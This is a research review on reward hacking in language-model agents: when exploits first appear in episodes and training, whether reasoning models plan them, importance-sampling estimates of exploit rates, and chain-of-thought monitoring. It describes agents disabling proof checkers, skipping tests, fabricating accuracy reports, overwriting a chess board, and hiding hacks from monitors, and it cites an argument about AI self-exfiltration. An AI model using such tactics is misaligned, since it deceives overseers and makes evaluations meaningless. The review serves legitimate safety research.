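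In *BenchShield* (2026), Zheng, Di and colleagues studied when exploits appear in records of longer tasks. They selected 456 records from more than 31,000 public runs of agents on three benchmarks, and people checked each one for reward hacking. They found 419 separate exploits or attempts across 314 of the records. The researchers then marked when each stage occurred, on a scale from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end.

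Agents began looking around their environment early, but the median first exploit attempt came at 0.60 and the median first success at 0.76. The weaknesses were there from the start, and agents had usually done legitimate work before they used them. The timing fits a search within the episode, but it does not show why the agents turned to exploits. Some may have given up on the task, while others may have needed a partly finished program before they could tamper with anything. The 314 cases also do not show how common exploits are, because Zheng and colleagues chose which runs to check and included some set up to elicit exploits.

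In 110 of the 419 cases, the agent got in through one weakness and obtained its reward through another. An agent that sees the result of its first step can look for the second weakness from there, whereas one that had to guess both in advance would need to make two unlikely choices at once. Seeing results also lets an agent drop a route that fails. In a task that asked for a formal proof, one agent earned full marks by submitting code that turned off the proof checker's central check. Its record shows that it also tried to edit some stored build files but abandoned the attempt.

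### Acting on foresight

In all these cases, the agent found the exploit by accident or by trying things. A planner might not need to try anything first, because it can imagine an action, predict that the evaluator will miss it, and then take it on purpose.

In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) bases an argument about future AI on this kind of foresight. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on a system's visible actions and their results, not on what the system was thinking. Nearly all reward functions for language models are behaviourist.

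A reward function that penalises only detected violations cannot distinguish a system that avoids breaking rules from one that avoids getting caught. Any real evaluator will miss some violations, so the function rewards avoiding detection more consistently than obeying the rules. Byrnes expects training to instil the motive to avoid getting caught. A system that plans could then apply that motive to violations it has never committed, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory.

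A system that learns by trial has to find each kind of violation before training can reinforce it. In Byrnes's account, training needs to reward only some kinds. The system can then use its own predictions to work out which others would succeed, and these may be quite unlike anything in its training.

One commenter objected that every reward covers actions over a limited period. A scheme that pays off only after that period would earn no reward in training, so training should not make a system want to carry it out. Byrnes replied that the length of a plan isn't tied to the length of the experience behind it. People judge a plan by whether its imagined results appeal to them. Byrnes's ten-year-old child, for example, is pursuing a 30-year career plan.

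Under this argument, the system still needs some exploration, because it must get away with some violations before it can learn the motive. Byrnes considers this easy, since slight flattery can gradually become manipulation, and failing to mention something that barely mattered can gradually become hiding misconduct. Each step is small enough for a policy to take by chance. If that is right, exploration limits how soon a system picks up minor habits of concealment but does little to limit the serious exploits it might plan later.

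Byrnes concedes that reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible policy. Foresight might even reduce exploration if a system avoids trying things that would change its goals, as Byrnes argued in the discussion of Turner's essay.

It is unclear how much of this applies to today's language models. Byrnes writes mainly about a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that plans with a learned model of the world, and extends the argument to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning. But *MONA*, an article about training agents that do not plan reward hacks, points out that a system can plan without an explicit planning procedure, by imitating patterns in the work of people who do plan. A chain of thought about what raters check may be this kind of imitated planning.

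A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that trial and error can produce the same behaviour as planning. A policy may cheat slightly at random, earn a reward and cheat a little more each time, until it cheats as reliably as a system that planned to from the start. The finished behaviour does not show whether the policy planned to cheat, but its earliest exploits might.

### Whether the first exploits are planned

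EleutherAI's method for estimating low exploit rates provides a test, because it assumes that a reasoning model that exploits an evaluator has usually thought about how to do so first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of programming exploits, saved checkpoints, and measured how often each checkpoint used types of exploit that were not in its training examples.

To obtain reasoning that leads to exploits, they trained a second copy of the model, called the donor, on exploitative programs with no reasoning attached. When the donor was then allowed to reason, it exploited the verifier in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally stated that intention. The researchers took the opening words of this reasoning, had the model under study continue from them, and counted the exploits. The estimate of the model's natural exploit rate is

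average of E × p(y) / q(y)

where y is the opening, p(y) is the probability that the model under study would begin that way, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. E is 1 if the finished program is a successful exploit and 0 if it isn't. This technique is called importance sampling.

Taking openings from a donor can save many rollouts, as the summariser example shows. Suppose the donor considers the raters' habits in half of its rollouts, while the summariser does so once in 1,000. Among 200 openings from the donor, about 100 concern the raters, and about five of these lead to the exploit. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the weights total 0.01. Averaged over all 200 openings, that gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the summariser's correct propensity for the exploit. Ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 rollouts to find five exploits.

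The estimate is right on average if the donor can produce every opening that the model can. But if most real exploits follow openings that the donor hardly ever writes, a limited sample will usually miss them and the estimate will be too low. EleutherAI checked the estimate by sampling the model directly, usually 64 times per problem at the earlier checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Directly measured rate | Error |
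|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The early estimates vary widely because each depends on between one and ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The same noise can push later estimates above 100%. The direct measurement at the first checkpoint is also rough, since EleutherAI saw only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. But if the true rate had been three in a billion, even one exploit would have been extremely unlikely.

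The reason for the low estimates was more informative than the estimates themselves. EleutherAI took the exploits found by direct sampling and searched the reasoning behind them for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
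| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits therefore looked accidental. In the decomposition, (1 − g) × u was larger than g × e at first, the reverse of the hypothetical case. The figure for checkpoint 6 is less reliable than the one for checkpoint 15 because it comes from only four exploits.

Planned exploits then grew much faster than unplanned ones. If these shares apply to the measured rates, exploits with none of the words rose from about 0.28% of attempts at checkpoint 15 to 1.1% at checkpoint 44, a fourfold increase. Exploits with at least one of the words rose from about 0.17% to 5.5%, more than thirtyfold.

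Searching for particular words is a crude test of planning, because a model could work out exactly what a verifier accepts without calling it a bypass. It might also have followed one of the hints in the problem descriptions, believing it was part of the specification. Some exploits that looked accidental may therefore have involved reasoning about the verifier, though perhaps without any intention to cheat.

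The experiment does support the other half of the mechanism, that thinking about an exploit makes a model more likely to use it. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the verifier in 0.029% of cases when it reasoned on its own, 4.1% when its reasoning began with five words of the donor's, and 18.6% when it began with 100. The effect depended heavily on the wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote openings that also encouraged the exploit, the rate stayed below 1%.

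This may be why the trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would emerge, even though the level of the estimates was far off. The estimates mostly tracked planned exploits, which were a minority at first but later became the majority. EleutherAI scored each method by how often it ranked an exploit that would become common above one that would not, so guessing would score 0.5. With data from the first few checkpoints, the donor's openings scored 1.00, openings from a fine-tuned model of another family scored 0.82, and Claude's scored 0.52. The perfect score came from the easy comparison described earlier.

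The study's main weakness as a test of exploration is that EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It chose fine-tuning because that allowed more experiments and gave more predictable results, and because its reinforcement learning software had technical problems. The shift from accidental to planned exploits therefore happened without the cycle of sampling and reward that is supposed to limit the search.

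Reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever reasoning came before the first rewarded exploits. If most of those exploits were accidents, training might at first strengthen innocent-looking reasoning that ends in exploitative code, and planning would speed up the growth of exploits more than their discovery. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained with GRPO similarly used a trick before it could explain why the trick worked. A model that already reasons readily about its evaluator when training begins might plan its first exploit instead.

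## Whether reasoning models start gaming evaluators sooner

A model that plans its first exploit might reach onset earlier than one that stumbles on it, but most of the evidence about reasoning models does not test this. People who say that reasoning models game their evaluators sooner may mean any of three claims:

- Finished reasoning models game evaluators more often than other models do.
- Reasoning models exploit a flaw the first time they meet it, without having learned that exploit in training.
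- Under the same training, an exploit takes hold at an earlier step in a model that reasons.

Only a comparison of training runs can show whether reasoning makes models start gaming evaluators sooner. A finished model that cheats often may have found its exploits late in a very long run, and one that cheats on an unfamiliar task may have earned rewards for cheating on similar tasks.

The forum essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which mostly found exploits by accident or learned them slowly, with recent models that reason about how people evaluate them. In one example, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 had to beat a strong chess program, and sometimes replaced it with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. The essay says the change could also come from two things other than reasoning. Recent models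 had much more reinforcement learning, and they were capable enough to carry out exploits that earlier models could not. It suggests comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

### How often finished models game their evaluators

Kunvar Thaman made a similar comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, giving 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompt did not mention evaluation or oversight. The models could read files used to grade their work, as in many public benchmarks.

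One task required a trained model and a report of its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the submitted model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

| Developer | Models with less emphasis on reasoning | Models with more emphasis on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.6% | R1-Zero: 13.9% |
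| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.9% | o1: 6.8%; o3-mini: 7.1%; o4-mini: 8.4%; o3: 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.9% |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative, because both models have the same architecture and pretraining. But DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model. R1-Zero may cheat more because it reasons, because reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, or because it missed the fine-tuning that taught V3 to behave like an assistant. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational. The Anthropic pair is even less informative about reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newer model and can also reason at length.

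The difference also depends on how hard the tasks are to solve honestly. Thaman made harder versions that took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12, and left the available exploits unchanged. V3's cheating rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. R1-Zero therefore cheated about six times as often as V3, down from about 23 times as often on the standard tasks.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning. In this test, a hint in a "reward" field conflicts with the user's instructions, and the model games the test if it follows the hint and answers with an odd number. The early and late checkpoints from OpenAI's capabilities training for o3 both reason before they answer, so the late checkpoint's greater tendency to follow such hints must come from the extra training.

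The late checkpoint followed the hint even when the researchers encoded it in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, and sometimes even when they said that following it would be misaligned. When they warned that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. It did not follow the hint when they renamed the field "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it was responding to the promise of a good score.

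The released version of o3 gamed the test less than the late checkpoint, probably because OpenAI had given it safety training in between. A finished model's cheating rate therefore also reflects later training, and is weak evidence of when the model first learned to cheat.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, also suggests reinforcement learning as a possible cause. If only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and checking whether it fits always scores better than giving up, and it earns the same reward as a proper derivation. The paper presents this as a conjecture and calls for a controlled training experiment to test it.

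### Gaming without practice on the exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text and tested models on them before training the models. In each puzzle, an agent moves around a grid and earns a visible reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer intended. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

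In the puzzle Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that lowers its visible reward only if a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, it can make dry plants look watered. In Sokoban, it can reach its goal sooner by pushing a box somewhere it can't be retrieved. The table shows how far each model's visible reward exceeded its hidden score.

| Puzzle | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (reasoning) |
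|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.4 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| Tomato Watering | 7.1 | 9.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Sokoban | 8.9 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

These models earned reward in unintended ways without training on the puzzles. But the reasoning models did not do so consistently more than the others, and the gaps need not come from planning. Every model took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that simply heads for the goal would do the same without reasoning about its evaluator.

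In a fourth puzzle, Boat Race, reasoning seems to have helped one model do the intended task. The boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track, so it can collect them without racing by moving back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum, while the Instruct version scored −9. Even when the researchers told the Instruct version to complete laps, it scored only 22. GPT-5-mini, however, got stuck moving back and forth over one arrow, and continued even after noticing this in its reasoning.

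Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between reward and intention, so the gap developed during training. In Boat Race, the larger models' visible reward rose to about 22 while their hidden score ended near zero.

The researchers blame this on poor exploration. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on the exploit before trying anything better. Here, limited exploration kept the models from finding the honest policy rather than the exploit. That explanation fits Boat Race well, because full laps earn more visible reward than moving back and forth, so a model that sampled enough laps could have learned to prefer them.

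Limited exploration explains Absent Supervisor less well. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more than the safe route, so training would favour it even if the model tried both. The researchers prompted the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. It explored more at first, but still settled on the shortcut after a longer time.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. They gave 17 models one attempt each at 38 research tasks, with instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade gaming the score. An evaluator model read the full record of each attempt, and automatic checks flagged actions such as reading hidden answers. They counted 105 cases of reward hacking, at least three from every model.

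How often models gamed the evaluator depended far more on the kind of task than on the model. They did so in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research, where they often controlled how to measure their own results, but in only 2.9% of attempts at narrower tasks, such as writing a fast program. One open-ended task was to certify a model's quality, and every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. A model's rank on a general ability index hardly predicted how often it gamed the evaluator (a correlation of 0.11 across 16 models).

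Huang and colleagues also looked for the moment when each agent turned to gaming. They could identify it in 51 attempts, at a median of 71% of the way through. In 27 of these, the agent had just observed something useful, such as exposed test answers. In the other 24, the turn came in the agent's own written reasoning. Reasoning can therefore lead an agent to an exploit within a single attempt. But the developers of these models have not disclosed every task they used in reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell which exploits were new to a model. For example, a model could easily have learned elsewhere to train on test data.

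### Plans that appear during training

Researchers have to watch a model during training to find out how plans and exploits develop together. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) is an early record of this. The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor an OpenAI reasoning model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, as it trained on programming tasks.

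The model found two exploits that quickly spread to nearly every training environment, until staff fixed the flaws. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the testing software to skip them. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these exploits, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions, so the model usually wrote out its plan in its reasoning.

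The researchers explain that once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, a cheat follows more naturally than an honest solution.

OpenAI also trained a less advanced model that could edit its tests, although its prompt prohibited this. The share of solutions that cheated rose steadily during training. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught a growing share of the cheating, and eventually almost all of it, because the intention to cheat became more explicit in the chain of thought. This fits EleutherAI's finding that reasoning about exploits was often absent from early exploits but common in later ones. It does not show whether planning made the first exploit arrive sooner, and OpenAI did not train a version without reasoning for comparison.

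### The same model trained with and without reasoning

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) made that comparison in an appendix to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 answers written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one copy's examples included a written chain of thought. They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

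To see which copy would exploit a flaw first, the researchers gave each response containing the word "absolutely" a bonus equal to half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores.

| Training step | Rollouts with "absolutely", no reasoning | Rollouts with "absolutely", reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model learned the exploit sooner, even though at the start it used the word a third as often as the model without reasoning. If the odds of the word grew at a steady rate between measurements, the word appeared in half of the rollouts at about step 51 with reasoning and step 80 without.

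Nearly all of this lead came from the early part of the run, when the reasoning model took fewer steps to get from a few per cent to between 15% and 20%. It then went from 15% to 96% in 30 steps, and the other model later went from 19% to 95%, also in 30 steps.

This is the most direct evidence that reasoning can lead to earlier onset, but it tests how quickly a rewarded behavior spreads once the model has found it, not how quickly the model finds it. Under the researchers' standard settings of 512 rollouts per step, the word would have appeared about five times in the first step with reasoning and 15 times without, so both models were earning the bonus from the start.

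It is also unclear why reasoning helped. Neither model was told about the bonus, so the reasoning model could not have worked it out in advance. It may have begun to plan a more emphatic style, which would make "absolutely" more likely in answers on many topics at once. The two copies also learned from different examples before the test, so some other difference between them might explain the lead. Bhaskar and colleagues report one run of each kind at four points in training, and another pair of runs could give a larger or smaller lead.

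They also looked for habits that the reward model might encourage without an added bonus. Reinforcement learning lengthened answers by about the same amount in both models (170 words with reasoning and 166 without), and it added more bullet points to the answers of the model without reasoning. But the share of answers containing self-praise rose by 22 percentage points with reasoning and 11 without, and the share that ended by trying to keep the user talking rose by 23 and 18 points. The researchers compared only the start and end of training, so these figures do not show which model picked up a habit first.

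### How reasoning can delay an exploit

Some reasoning models have learned exploits slowly or not at all. EleutherAI's Qwen 3 models barely learned their exploits, and two GPT-OSS models in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues learned exploits only when the prompt described them. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode turned off, learned to replace run_tests() within about 100 steps. These experiments used different exploits and settings, so they cannot show that reasoning slows learning. They do show that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning an exploit quickly.

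One reason may be that reasoning also makes honest work more successful, which reduces an exploit's advantage over the model's other answers when the exploit earns no more than a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues predict which exploits will spread using a score that multiplies an exploit's propensity by its expected advantage. Suppose the evaluator accepts an exploit 60% of the time. If it accepts 20% of the model's answers when the model doesn't reason, the exploit's expected advantage is 1.0. If reasoning raises acceptance to 50%, the expected advantage falls to 0.2, and reasoning would have to make the exploit five times as likely to keep the score the same. If reasoning raised acceptance above 60%, training would discourage the exploit, however often the model used it.

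The test with "absolutely" left out this effect, because the bonus was added to the score for the answer. Its result therefore applies better to exploits that add something unnecessary, such as an irrelevant citation, than to exploits that replace the work, such as a program that tampers with its tests.

Reasoning improved the models' ordinary work in the main experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.1 on WildBench, a test of chat ability, compared with 33.2 for the version without reasoning. In the re-examination of the study by Wen's team, a model that was given full passages and wrote out its reasoning also became more accurate as its reward rose.

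This protection disappears when honest work rarely succeeds. Better reasoning cannot help a model solve an impossible programming task, but it can still help the model get around the tests. The higher cheating rates on Thaman's harder tasks fit this pattern. Reasoning might delay gaming on tasks it helps a model solve and hasten it on tasks the model still cannot solve. No study has tested this by varying reasoning and difficulty together.

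### When the plan is missing from the written reasoning

Measuring planning by reading a chain of thought assumes that the model writes its plans down. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as a sensible way to save time. The other 28% might have been accidental, or the models might have planned them without saying so.

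Training can make the second possibility more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one small run that was not part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

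If those features reliably indicate the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change.

A model can hack silently without planning the hack. Some of the model's early hacks were also silent, and the pressure may have led it to use exploits that needed no planning. But the result means that researchers can underestimate planning if they search the reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass", as EleutherAI did. EleutherAI did not put its models under this pressure, though the models' developers might have discouraged such language in earlier training.

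The same problem could distort a comparison of when models start cheating. If researchers date the start from the first time a model states an intention to cheat, a model that hides its plans will appear to start late, and a model without written reasoning will never appear to start. Researchers can avoid this by checking the finished work, for example by running each program on a second, complete set of tests.

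### What a decisive test would compare

A better test than the one with "absolutely" would use one model that can answer with reasoning on or off. Researchers would train one copy in each mode, on the same problems and against the same evaluator. The evaluator should see only the final answer, because phrases such as "Thought process:" can fool judges, and the reasoning itself might affect their scores.

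The exploit should be rare enough for the search to matter, perhaps with a propensity of one in 10,000. The researchers would measure this propensity in both modes before training. About 100,000 rollouts would contain ten exploits on average, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. They would also need to measure how often the evaluator accepts the exploits from each mode, since a planned exploit may be more convincing than an accidental one.

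Researchers cannot equalise both the number of rollouts and the compute when they compare models with and without reasoning. If reasoning makes a rollout ten times as long, the model without reasoning can draw about ten times as many rollouts with the same compute. Reasoning would then shorten the search only if it increased exposure more than tenfold. Researchers would therefore need one comparison with equal rollouts and another with equal compute, and a developer with a fixed compute budget would care more about the second.

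They would also need many runs, because the wait for a first reward depends so much on luck. They would need about 30 runs in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in the average wait, and about six to detect a fivefold difference. They should record both the step at which an exploit is first rewarded and the step at which exploits make up half of all rollouts, to distinguish finding exploits sooner from exploits spreading faster once found.

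Testing two kinds of exploit would help to explain any difference. The model could work out the first kind, such as a flaw in how the tests receive their inputs, from the problem description. The second would be an arbitrary bonus, like the one for "absolutely", that the model could not find by reasoning. If reasoning sped up learning of only the first kind, the model would probably be planning around the evaluator. If it sped up both, as the result from Bhaskar and colleagues suggests it might, reasoning would also have some more general effect on how rewards change a model.

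In further runs, the researchers could fine-tune the two copies until the exploit had the same exposure in both, much as Lyu and colleagues planted exploits at chosen rates. If reasoning matters only because it makes exploits more likely at the start, the two copies should then reach onset at about the same time, provided their honest success is also equal. If the copy that reasons still reached onset earlier, that would mean reasoning also helps training reinforce an exploit once the model has found one.
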